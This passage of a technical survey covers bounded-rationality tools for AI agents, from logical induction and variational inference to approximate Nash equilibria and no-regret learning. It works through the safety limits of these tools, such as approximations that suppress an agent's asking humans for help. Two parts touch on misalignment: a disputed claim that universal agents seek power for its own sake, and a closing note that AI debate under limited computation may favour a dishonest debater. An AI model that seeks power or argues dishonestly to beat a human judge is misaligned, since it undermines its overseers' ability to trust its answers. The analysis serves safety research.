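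Garrabrant and colleagues note that the same method works with a smaller class of traders, such as those that run in linear time, but that some properties will be lost. To find which properties are at risk, one can check whether the smaller class still contains the trader used in each property's proof. For example, one theorem states that the price of a statement that can't be refuted never settles at 0. The trader in its proof buys another share each time the price halves, and writing its orders for day $n$ takes time of order $n^3\log n$. This proof therefore doesn't apply to a market that considers only linear-time traders, though a proof with a faster trader might.

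Garrabrant and colleagues left open the empirical question of whether a small collection of simple traders, with prices found by a standard method such as gradient descent, would reason well about logic.

### Cooperation with limited proofs

Limits on reasoning also matter when programs can read each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does. But a program that can read its opponent's code could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, so two copies would cooperate. This is fragile, because one extra space in one program's code makes both defect.

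A more robust program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Two such programs cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, which states that if a system can prove "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true", it can prove $\varphi$ itself. Let $\varphi$ be "both programs cooperate". If $\varphi$ is provable, both programs find the proof and cooperate, which makes $\varphi$ true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove $\varphi$. The programs find that proof and cooperate.

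The argument fails if the programs can search only for proofs up to some maximum length, because a proof may exist that is too long for them to find. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for limited proof lengths and shows that cooperation survives if the limits are large enough for the programs to find the proof of cooperation. The limit a program needs grows with the length of the code it has to reason about, including its opponent's.

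Suppose the shortest proof has 10,000 characters and one program stops searching at 9,000. It finds no proof and defects. The other program can't prove that the first will cooperate, because that is false, so it defects too. Cooperation therefore disappears abruptly when the search limit is too low. But as long as the proof system proves only true statements, a program of this kind never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so it is protected from exploitation however short its search.

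By Löb's theorem, an agent that could prove "whatever I can prove is true" for every statement could prove every statement, including false ones. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes Critch's approach as keeping Löb's theorem and giving up the assumption that whatever the agent can prove is true. It proposes other logics for an agent's beliefs that also avoid the problem, but leaves open whether agents that use them would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Critch's argument relies on Löb's theorem, so a separate proof would be needed to show that these agents cooperate.

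### From beliefs to decisions

Logical induction produces probabilities and does not choose actions. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer developed a related standard, bounded inductive rationality, for agents that face a long series of decisions. It replaces traders with hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that keep their promises of high reward.

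Suppose the agent can choose every day between a sure 0.15 and a ticket that pays 1 if a new remote digit of π is a 7. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and predicts a reward of 0.50. When the agent tests it, the average reward is about 0.10, so the agent stops relying on it. Another hypothesis recommends the sure payment and correctly predicts 0.15 every time, so the agent learns to take the sure payment. If the payment were 0.05, the agent would learn to take the ticket. Oesterheld and his co-authors prove in general that such agents learn to value random and pseudorandom lotteries at their expected reward.

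They also prove a folk theorem, a type of result about the range of outcomes that rational players can reach when they interact repeatedly. The range is usually wide, so knowing that every agent meets the standard is not enough to predict whether they will cooperate.

Requiring an agent to test hypotheses is dangerous in environments with traps, as is Monte Carlo AIXI's random exploration. Some efficiently computable hypothesis recommends opening the tiger's door and predicts a reward of 10. An agent that meets the standard must keep testing such hypotheses. It can do so less and less often, but if the tiger is fatal, a single test kills the agent.

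Research from 2026 uses logical induction mainly as a model of how agents understand themselves. One proposal defines an action as a belief that makes itself true. If a predictor is connected to a robot arm that moves whenever the predictor expects it to, the predictor can learn this pattern, and the expectation then serves as a decision. The same work describes the original criterion as too strong, partly because it requires the price for the $n$th digit of π to be nearly right by day $n$. It suggests protecting the prices only against traders that are simple by some measure. Every proof that depends on a more complicated trader would then need replacing.

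The order in which a logical inductor lists its traders can act like a preference. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and uses a logical inductor to predict the result of each choice. Garrabrant showed that with some orders, the agent takes the $5 because traders near the start of the list make it expect something bad to happen if it takes the $10. Since it never takes the $10, bets on what would happen if it did are never settled, and no trader can profit by correcting the mistake. This resembles the prior that makes AIXI expect punishment for leaving a fixed policy. Reordering the traders can fix this case, but a designer would have to know which beliefs the agent will never test.

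## Replacing exact inference with optimization: variational inference

A Bayesian agent's posterior is easy to define but usually takes far too long to calculate. Variational inference uses optimization to find the closest distribution in some simpler family and replaces the posterior with it. Like logical induction, this changes the standard the agent has to meet, since the agent's probabilities only have to be as close to the posterior as the family allows. Variational inference is also in everyday use, which logical induction is not.

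### Why exact inference is out of reach

The hard part of calculating a posterior is rescaling the probabilities so they sum to one. This requires the evidence, which is the overall probability of the data, summed over every hypothesis. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) gives the example of sorting data points into clusters with unknown centres. With three clusters and 100 points, the evidence has a separate term for each of the $3^{100}$ (about $5\times10^{47}$) possible assignments.

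Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard in belief networks, which are models where each variable's probabilities depend directly on certain others. A method that was fast for every network, even one that avoided going through the terms one by one, could also quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists think is impossible. Inference is this hard because a network can represent a logical formula with coin flips as its inputs. The probability that the formula is true is above zero exactly when some combination of inputs satisfies it, and deciding whether one exists is a standard NP-hard problem.

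Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximate inference is also NP-hard. One can build a network in which some conditional probability is 0 if the formula has no solution and almost 1 if it has one, so even an estimate within 0.49 of the true probability would show whether a solution exists. CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* lists both results and concludes that the only option is to simplify the problem.

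Both theorems concern the worst case, and *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* notes that some classes of network are easier. Still, the theorems make it very unlikely that any fast method has a small error for every model. So a guarantee of small error has to assume something about the model, or somebody has to check the error after each run.

### The evidence lower bound

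Let $x$ be the data, $z$ the unknown quantities and $q$ the approximation. The KL divergence of $q$ from the posterior is the average, under $q$, of $\log q(z)-\log p(z\mid x)$. Since $p(z\mid x)=p(z,x)/p(x)$, this rearranges to

$$\log p(x)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(z,x)-\log q(z)\big]}_{\text{evidence lower bound}}$$

The left side doesn't depend on $q$, so raising the last term lowers the divergence by the same amount. A divergence is never negative, so the last term can't exceed the log of the evidence, which is why it is called the evidence lower bound. Besides $q$, it contains only $p(z,x)$, the prior probability of $z$ times the probability $z$ gives to the data, which is usually quick to calculate for a given $z$.

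The direction of the divergence matters for safety. Suppose the exact posterior gives a valve a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of bursting. An approximation that gives the valve a 100% chance of being safe has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.9)$, or about 0.11 (divergences from here on use natural logarithms unless given in bits). In the opposite direction the divergence is infinite, because the approximation gives bursting zero probability while the posterior gives it 10%.

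Variational inference usually minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, where $q$ is the approximation and $p$ is the exact posterior. Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019) explain in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* that this direction is used largely for convenience. It requires averages only under $q$, while the other direction requires averages under $p$. It penalizes $q$ heavily for giving weight to possibilities that have almost no probability under $p$, but only lightly for ignoring a risk.

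The optimizer may also miss the best member of the family. When Blei and colleagues fitted a clustering model from ten random starting points, each run ended at a different value of the lower bound.

### Two correlated variables

The most common family, mean-field, treats the unknown quantities as independent. Suppose the exact posterior for two quantities is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 for each and a correlation of 0.95. The best independent approximation gets both means right but gives each quantity a variance of $1-0.95^2=0.0975$, or a standard deviation of about 0.31 instead of 1. This is the uncertainty that would remain about one quantity if the other were known. A wider approximation would give weight to combinations that the posterior almost rules out, such as one quantity being high and the other low.

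Suppose the agent must ask a human whenever a standard deviation exceeds 0.5. It would always ask if it used the exact posterior, but it never asks if it uses the approximation. The approximation gives each quantity a 0.3% chance of being off by more than 0.94, when the true chance is 35%.

Lowering the threshold isn't a dependable fix, because the approximation can also overstate uncertainty. Suppose the two quantities are a model's weights on two inputs that always had opposite values in the training data, such as +1 and −1. The data then determine the difference between the weights fairly well, but not their sum.

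| New case | Exact standard deviation of the prediction | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs +1 and −1, as in training | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Inputs +1 and +1, unlike training | 1.97 | 0.44 |

The approximation assigns the same uncertainty to both cases, so no threshold can make the agent ask about the unfamiliar case but not the familiar one.

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves part of this pattern for Bayesian linear regression with a prior that treats all directions alike. The mean-field variance of a prediction, averaged over the training inputs, is never smaller than the exact variance. In an extreme case with very many inputs, it doesn't fall below the prior's variance, as if the model had learned nothing. Multiplying all the variances by the same factor below 1 can correct the predictive variance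 for familiar inputs, but it worsens overconfidence about unfamiliar ones.

### Guarantees for the approximation itself

One response is to prove something about the approximation directly, without comparing it with the posterior. PAC-Bayes bounds (for "probably approximately correct") do this. Suppose the loss on each case is between 0 and 1, and the $n$ training examples are independent draws from the same source as future cases. A standard version of the bound states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every distribution $q$ over hypotheses satisfies

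$$\mathbb{E}_q[\text{future loss}]\le\mathbb{E}_q[\text{training loss}]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior})+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The divergence here is from the prior, so a computer can calculate it without knowing the posterior. The bound also holds for whatever $q$ the optimizer stops at, even a poor one.

With 10,000 examples, a divergence of 5 and $\delta=0.01$, the last term is about 0.027, which is too large to rule out a disaster that happens once in 1,000 cases. Getting the term to 0.001 would take about nine million examples, although a tighter version of the bound needs only about 15,000 when there are no training errors. The assumption of independent examples is a bigger obstacle for agents, because an agent's actions affect what data it sees next.

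According to *Variational Bernstein-von Mises theorem with increasing parameter dimension* (Yan, Xu and Wang, 2025), Pierre Alquier and colleagues proved in 2016 that a variational approximation in the PAC-Bayes setting converges as fast as the distribution it replaces.

Wang and Blei (2017), in *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes*, prove that the variational approximation concentrates on the true parameters as the data grow without limit, just as the exact posterior does in ordinary models. They assume that some true setting of a fixed number of parameters generated the data, that the prior gives weight to settings near it, and that the data can distinguish it from settings further away. They also assume that the variational version of the likelihood looks like a normal curve near the true setting.

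Even in the limit, however, the mean-field approximation understates the spread by the same formula as in the two-variable example. Suppose the exact standard deviation after $n$ observations is $10/\sqrt n$ and the correlation stays at 0.95. With the exact posterior, the agent would keep asking a human until it had 400 observations, while with the approximation it would stop at 39. The approximation's 95% interval would contain the truth about 46% of the time, however much data the agent had.

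Yan and colleagues replace the limit with bounds for finite amounts of data. In regular cases, one step of their argument has an error of order $\sqrt{p^3/n}$, where $p$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of observations. Ignoring constants, a model with 1,000 parameters would need well over a billion observations to make that error small.

### Checking the error after a run

The value of the lower bound is little help in judging an approximation, because without the evidence, we can't tell how far it is below its maximum. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) proposes a test that doesn't need the evidence. It draws samples from the approximation and calculates the ratio $p(z,x)/q(z)$ for each. If the approximation is too narrow, a few samples far from its centre will have enormous ratios. The test fits a curve to the largest ratios to estimate $\hat k$,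 which measures how extreme they are. Yao and colleagues consider the approximation good if $\hat k$ is below 0.5 and unreliable if it is above 0.7.

For the two correlated quantities, the value that $\hat k$ estimates equals their correlation. The test should therefore reject the approximation at a correlation of 0.95. But the approximation would pass at a correlation just below 0.7, even though its standard deviations would be almost 30% too small.

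The test also cannot detect when the approximation leaves out a possibility altogether, because all the samples come from the approximation. This matters for safety because the approximation that treated the valve as certainly safe would get a perfect result. Huggins and colleagues found poor approximations with small values of $\hat k$ in their experiments. *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024), which estimates distances to exploding stars, reports that $\hat k$ was not an effective guide to the quality of its approximations.

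Yao and colleagues' second test simulates many data sets from the model, using known parameter values, and checks whether the approximation's estimates are too high or too low on average. Passing it doesn't show that the approximation is good for the data at hand.

Even when the divergence of the approximation from the posterior is known to be small, the approximation's variance may be far too small. Huggins and colleagues give examples where the divergence is below 0.12 but the posterior's variance is arbitrarily many times larger than the approximation's. In these examples, the approximation is a standard normal distribution, and the posterior has a similar centre but much heavier tails. *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression* (2020) shows that when the posterior at each point is normal, a small enough divergence limits the errors in its mean and variance.

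Huggins and colleagues instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the version based on squared distances is at most $\varepsilon$, each of the approximation's means and standard deviations is off by at most $\varepsilon$. To bound the distance, they combine the evidence lower bound with a matching upper bound and information about the approximation's tails.

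This gives a way to correct a threshold rule. If the distance is at most 0.1, an agent that asks a human whenever the approximate standard deviation exceeds 0.4 will ask whenever the exact one exceeds 0.5. For the two correlated quantities, the distance is about 1.09, so the corrected threshold would be below zero and the agent would have to ask every time.

### Thompson sampling with an approximate posterior

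An agent's errors in inference can also affect what it learns next. One example is Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis from the posterior and acts as if it were true. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions with unknown average rewards. Under standard assumptions, the regret of exact Thompson sampling grows no faster than $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, so the average loss per step shrinks to zero. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) prove in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* that even a small constant error in the posterior can destroy this guarantee.

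Suppose action 1 is better than action 2 by 0.1 per step, but the agent's prior gives action 2 a 90% chance of being better. The prior also treats the difference between the actions as independent of action 2's reward, so trying action 2 reveals nothing about which is better. Exact Thompson sampling would try action 1 about 10% of the time at first and learn from the results. As in the valve example, an approximation can ignore the 10% chance that action 1 is better and still have a divergence of only 0.11 from the exact posterior. The agent then always chooses action 2, so the exact posterior stays at 90%, the same approximation stays within 0.11 of that posterior forever, and the regret after $T$ steps is $0.1T$.

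If the divergence is in the opposite direction, the approximation can't leave out action 1 entirely, but it can give action 2 too much weight. With an error of 0.01, an agent using the approximation can choose action 2 about 1% of the time forever, even after the exact posterior is almost certain that action 1 is better. This failure requires only that the prior gives the worse action some chance of being better.

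Forced exploration can repair the first failure but not the second. At step $t$, the agent takes a completely random action with probability $p_t$, which shrinks to zero slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite, as with $1/t$. The exact posterior then becomes certain of the best action. If the approximation still gave a 10% chance to an action whose probability under the exact posterior was $\delta$, its divergence would include the term $0.1\ln(0.1/\delta)$, which grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches zero. So if the divergence stays below a fixed limit, however large, the approximation must also become certain of the best action.

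The proof covers normally distributed rewards with a known variance and independent normal priors. It also covers a broader class of reward distributions if the average rewards lie in a bounded range and the prior density has positive upper and lower bounds there. It shows that average regret shrinks to zero but gives no rate. In simulations with 50 actions and 3,000 steps, forced exploration lowered the regret of mean-field variational inference. But the agent has to keep trying every action forever, so this repair, like other random exploration, is unsafe if an action can be fatal.

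Later results identify cases that avoid these failures. In 2020, Eric Mazumdar and colleagues studied Langevin sampling, which moves towards hypotheses with higher posterior probability while adding random noise. They proved that regret grows only logarithmically if the distributions are smooth and single-peaked in a strong sense, and if the sampling error shrinks as the posterior narrows. In 2022, Ziyi Huang and colleagues proved that a constant error is tolerable in bandits with yes-or-no rewards if two suitable divergences are bounded. Their method chooses actions using adjusted quantiles of the approximate posterior instead of samples. In 2023, Pierre Clavier, Tom Huix and Alain Durmus showed that a Gaussian variational method nearly matches exact Thompson sampling when rewards depend linearly on known features.

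### Variational versions of universal agents

*Variational Solomonoff Induction* (2021) sketches how to apply the same method to the universal prior. A neural network generates programs, and training rewards it for programs that are short and give the data a high probability, with a bonus for variety. On average, this reward plus the bonus equals the evidence lower bound. The method works only if each program's probability for the data is quick to calculate, so it has to exclude slow programs from the start. The quality of the result depends on how well the network generalizes to programs that were not in its training.

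In the example with two buttons, AIXI starts with weights of 0.8 on program A and 0.2 on program B. An approximation that keeps only A has a divergence of just 0.22. The original mixture gives every event at least 0.2 times its true probability, but if B is true, the approximation gives zero probability to what actually happens. No one can reliably measure such a divergence for the full universal prior, because algorithms can approach its probabilities only from below and so cannot compute the close upper bound that Huggins and colleagues' check would need.

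*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* applies variational ideas to Self-AIXI, the agent that predicts its own actions. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's next few actions can share with what happens afterwards. If each of four actions has a different result, empowerment is 2 bits. In a locked cell where all four have the same result, it is 0. Replacing the exact distribution over actions with an approximation gives

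$$\text{variational empowerment}=\text{empowerment}-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i)\Big]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $\zeta$ is the agent's prediction of its own actions. As the agent learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$ and the last term shrinks to zero. The paper infers that a universal agent maximizes empowerment. It concludes that such an agent may seek power for its own sake, where earlier explanations treat power as a means to reward. Given two regions with the same immediate reward, the agent would prefer the one that left it more options.

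The equation doesn't establish this conclusion. Learning removes the last term, but the derivation doesn't show that empowerment itself grows. For an agent in the locked cell, the divergence might fall from 1 bit to 0, which would raise variational empowerment from −1 to 0 without giving the agent any control. If the highest reward were inside the cell, learning the optimal policy would lead the agent into it, and its empowerment would fall from 2 bits to 0. An agent whose designers added empowerment to its reward would have the extra motive, but the motive would come from their choice of goal, not from approximating AIXI.

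The paper also assumes that the true environment is in the agent's model class, that the agent has unlimited computing power and memory, and that it can tractably approximate empowerment. A runnable agent violates the second assumption by definition. It also can't calculate $\pi^*$, so it can't directly measure the divergence that its learning is supposed to remove.

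## Replacing an equilibrium that is hard to compute: Nash equilibrium and PPAD

Variational inference replaces a posterior that a single agent can't calculate in time. Nash equilibrium poses a similar problem for guarantees about several agents. A theorem about behavior at equilibrium applies only to agents that reach one, and there is probably no fast general method for finding one.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player $i$ has a mixed strategy $x_i$, which gives a probability to each of its actions. No player can gain by switching to some action $a$ while the others' strategies $x_{-i}$ stay the same:

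$$u_i(x)\ge u_i(a,x_{-i})\quad\text{for every player } i\text{ and action } a$$

Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected payoff. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. Computer scientists usually scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so an ε of 0.1 is a tenth of the largest possible difference in payoff.

### The end-of-a-line problem

John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has an equilibrium. His proof, like the logical induction algorithm, uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, and it gives no fast way to find the fixed point. The usual way to show a problem is hard is to prove it NP-complete. But *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) explains that NP-complete problems seem to owe much of their difficulty to the possibility that no solution exists, whereas a Nash equilibrium always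 exists.

Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD for problems like this. Its central problem, called end of a line, concerns a graph with a node for every string of $m$ bits. Two small circuits, $S$ and $P$, describe the graph. For each node, $S$ outputs a candidate successor and $P$ outputs a candidate predecessor, and there is an arrow from $x$ to $y$ if $S(x)=y$ and $P(y)=x$. Every node therefore has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. The node 00…0 starts a line. That line must end somewhere, and the task is to find any node other than 00…0 where a line starts or ends.

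With 100 bits, the graph has about $10^{30}$ nodes. Following the arrows from 00…0 always leads to a solution, but it may take nearly that many steps, and nobody knows a general method that is much faster. PPAD consists of the problems that a polynomial-time program can translate into this one.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a Nash equilibrium with three players is PPAD-complete, meaning that the problem is in PPAD and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. They built games in which small groups of players act as arithmetic gates. One player's probability of choosing an action represents a number, and the equilibrium conditions force another player's probability to equal, for example, the sum of two such numbers. Together, the gates compute a function, and the game's equilibria correspond to the function's fixed points. A gate that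 compares two numbers can't be reliable when they are equal, so the construction averages results over a small grid of nearby points.

Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, extended the result to two-player games, which many researchers had expected to be easier to solve. They also proved that the problem stays PPAD-complete even if the equilibrium may have an error of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of actions each player has.

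These theorems concern the worst case. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, an old method for two-player games, appears to be efficient in practice. Linear programming solves two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, in polynomial time.

### What approximate equilibria offer

Daskalakis and colleagues warn that an approximate equilibrium, which allows a small error, may not be close to an exact one. Suppose two factories each choose whether to treat their waste or dump it. Treating the waste earns a factory 0.01 more than dumping it, whatever the other does, while dumping costs the other factory 0.9. In the only exact equilibrium, both treat their waste. But if both dump it, neither could gain more than 0.01 by switching, so this is an approximate equilibrium with an ε of 0.01. A theorem that nobody dumps waste at an exact equilibrium would therefore not hold at this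 approximate one, where both factories do.

Finding even an approximate equilibrium can take a long time. In 2003, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta proved that a simple one always exists, in which each player picks at random from a list of roughly $(\ln n)/\varepsilon^2$ actions. One could get such lists by sampling from an exact equilibrium, since a sample of that size gives nearly the right average payoff for all $n$ of the opponent's actions at once. Without an exact equilibrium to sample from, their algorithm tries every pair of lists, which takes time

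$$n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$$

For a fixed ε, this is quasi-polynomial: it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than $2^n$. With a million actions and an ε of 0.1, each list has about 1,400 entries, ignoring constants, and there are more than $10^{8000}$ lists.

*Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) proved that this running time is nearly the best possible for some fixed ε. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, which states that solving the end-of-a-line problem takes time roughly exponential in the size of its circuits.

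Fast algorithms exist when larger errors are acceptable. One guarantees an ε of 0.5 in three steps. The first player picks any action, and the second player picks the best reply. The first player then finds the best reply to that and flips a coin to choose between its two actions. Half the time, each player's action is a best reply to the other's, so neither can gain more than 0.5 by switching. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, October 2026) reduced the best guarantee for two players from about 0.333 to about 0.310, using an algorithm and proof developed with help from OpenAI's Codex. An error of almost a third of the payoff range is still too large for most safety arguments.

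Approximation is harder with more players. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, proved, again assuming the hypothesis for PPAD, that for every fixed ε below 1 there is a number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm finds an ε-approximate equilibrium. At an ε of 1, every combination of strategies qualifies. Their result also holds if a fixed fraction of the players may gain more than ε.

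In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which implies that a circuit problem closely related to equilibrium remains PPAD-hard even if a small fraction of the gates may fail. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, had assumed this conjecture and the hypothesis for PPAD to show that Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's algorithm is also nearly the best possible as ε shrinks towards zero.

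In October, OpenAI announced a refutation of the original exponential time hypothesis, which concerns logical formulas. Deng and colleagues note that this doesn't directly contradict the version for PPAD, whose wording already allows for savings of the size OpenAI reported. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The result therefore makes no practical difference, though it is a reason to be less confident in the hypothesis for PPAD. The PPAD-completeness theorems don't depend on either hypothesis.

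### Correlated equilibrium in the game of Chicken

The main substitutes for Nash equilibrium let the players' choices be correlated. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or goes straight. The table gives the first driver's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second swerves | Second goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

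The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3, which gives each action an expected payoff of 4.67 for the other driver, and they crash with probability 1/9.

Now suppose a traffic light picks one of the four outcomes at random and tells each driver only their own action. If neither driver can gain by disobeying, the light's probabilities form a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. For example, the light could pick "both swerve" with probability 1/2 and each of the two outcomes where only one driver swerves with probability 1/4. A driver told to swerve then knows there is a 2/3 chance that the other was told the same, so both actions have an expected payoff of 4.67 and disobeying gains nothing. A driver told to go straight knows that the other was told to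 swerve, and gets 7 for obeying instead of 6.

Linear programming can find a correlated equilibrium because each condition is linear in the probabilities of the outcomes. If $p_{SS}$ is the probability that both swerve and $p_{SG}$ is the probability that only the first does, the first driver obeys an instruction to swerve if

$$6p_{SS}+2p_{SG}\ge 7p_{SS}+0p_{SG}$$

Nash equilibrium also requires the players to choose independently. Each outcome's probability must then be the product of the probabilities with which the players choose their actions, so the problem is no longer linear.

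The same linear program can find the correlated equilibrium with the most crashes.

| Equilibrium | Average payoff per driver | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, one driver swerves | 4.50 | 0% |
| Nash, both randomize | 4.67 | 11% |
| Correlated, highest payoff | 5.25 | 0% |
| Correlated, most crashes | 3.60 | 20% |

A guarantee that drivers crash at most one time in nine therefore holds for Nash equilibrium but not for correlated equilibrium, where they can crash up to one time in five. Correlated equilibrium is easier to compute and can be better for everyone, but it also allows worse outcomes.

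Linear programming is fast relative to the size of the payoff table, but the table can be enormous. In a game with many moves, a strategy specifies an action for every situation, so there may be exponentially many strategies. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) shows that computing an exact correlated equilibrium for such games is in PPAD, and reduces a PPAD-hard version of approximate Nash equilibrium to a form of this problem. The reduction adds a matching game that makes the players' choices nearly independent, so their correlated equilibrium is almost a Nash equilibrium.

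### No-regret learning

Players can reach a weaker kind of equilibrium without a traffic light or a linear program if they use no-regret learning. A no-regret learner plays the same game many times, and its average regret against every fixed action shrinks to zero. One simple method gives each action a weight, multiplies that weight by $e^{\eta u}$ after a round in which the action would have earned $u$, and chooses actions with probability proportional to their weights. With a well-chosen learning rate $\eta$, the total regret after $T$ rounds with $n$ actions and payoffs between 0 and 1 is at most $\sqrt{(T\ln n)/2}$, whatever the other players do.

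If all the players learn like this, the average of their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing its instruction. In a correlated equilibrium, a player also can't gain by changing its action after hearing the instruction. When each player has only two actions, as in Chicken, the two conditions are the same.

For Chicken, this guarantees that if each driver's average regret is at most ε, the average chance of a crash is at most $(1+2\varepsilon)/5$. After 10,000 rounds, with payoffs of up to 7, average regret is at most about 0.041, so the average chance of a crash is below 22%. This bound is weaker than the 11% at Nash equilibrium, but it applies to learners that anyone can run, over a stated number of rounds. Some learning rules may do much better.

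Learning rules that lead to Nash equilibrium itself are harder to obtain. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) finds that they exist for games without certain kinds of ties but are probably intractable to compute.

### A guarantee that survives

Tim Roughgarden showed in 2009 that many limits on the harm done by selfish behaviour also apply to no-regret learners. These limits compare the total cost at equilibrium with the lowest total cost that the players could achieve together. Suppose $C_i(s)$ is player $i$'s cost when everyone's actions are $s$, $C(s)$ is the total, and $s^*$ is the best plan for the group. A game is smooth if there are numbers λ and μ, with μ below 1, such that for every $s$

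$$\sum_i C_i(s^*_i,s_{-i})\le\lambda C(s^*)+\mu C(s)$$

The left side adds up what each player would pay if that player alone switched to its part of the best plan. At equilibrium, nobody gains by switching, so the total cost $C(s)$ is no higher than the left side. Therefore $C(s)\le\lambda C(s^*)+\mu C(s)$, which rearranges to

$$C(s)\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}C(s^*)$$

The argument uses the equilibrium only to show that no player gains by switching to one particular fixed action. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains on average from such a switch either, so the same bound holds. If each of $n$ players has average regret of at most ε, the bound rises by only $n\varepsilon/(1-\mu)$.

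For example, suppose the delay on every road equals the number of cars on it. If $x$ drivers use a road and the best plan puts $y$ there, each of those $y$ drivers would face a delay of at most $x+1$ on it if they switched to it while the others kept their routes. For whole numbers, $y(x+1)$ is at most $\tfrac53y^2+\tfrac13x^2$, so the game is smooth with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, and the total delay under selfish driving is at most 2.5 times that of the best plan. If the best plan for 100 drivers has a total delay of 1,000 minutes and each driver's average regret is half a minute, the total delay averages at most 2,575 minutes.

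This bound covers only the total. If a safety property concerns a rare accident that adds little to the average delay, a smoothness proof doesn't help.

### A guarantee that is lost

An action is strictly dominated if some other action is better whatever the other players do. Strictly dominated actions have zero probability in every Nash equilibrium and every correlated equilibrium. But Yannick Viossat and Andriy Zapechelnyuk pointed out in 2013 that a coarse correlated equilibrium can give positive probability only to strictly dominated actions.

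Suppose two delivery robots meet in a corridor, and each scores 1 if both keep to their left or both keep to their right, and 0 otherwise. Each robot can also keep to either side carelessly, which scrapes the wall and lowers its score by 0.1 whatever the other does. Suppose both are always careless, and both keep left in half of their meetings and right in the other half. Each scores 0.9 per meeting. A robot that always kept carefully to the left would match the other only half the time and average 0.5. No fixed action does better than 0.9, so neither robot has any regret, even though both scrape the wall every time.

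A proof that rational robots never scrape the wall therefore doesn't carry over to every no-regret learner, though it does to the learner with exponential weights. A careful action earns 0.1 more than its careless version in every round, so after 1,000 rounds at a learning rate of 0.03, the careless version's weight falls to about a twentieth of the careful one's.

One could also require low regret for every rule of the form "whenever you chose action A, choose B instead". Fast learning methods can meet this stronger standard, and they lead to correlated equilibrium. If a robot's average regret for replacing both careless actions with careful ones is at most 0.005, it can be careless in at most 5% of meetings, because each careless action gives it 0.1 less than its careful replacement would.

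### Debate between limited players

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge decides who wins. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. They proved that, with optimal debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Some of these problems probably take exponential time to solve directly.

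Debate is a two-player zero-sum game, in which the average strategies of no-regret learners approach a Nash equilibrium, so PPAD-hardness is not the obstacle. But learners can only reach an equilibrium among the strategies available to them, and the honest strategy in the proof may require exponential computation. An equilibrium between computationally limited debaters may therefore favour the dishonest one.

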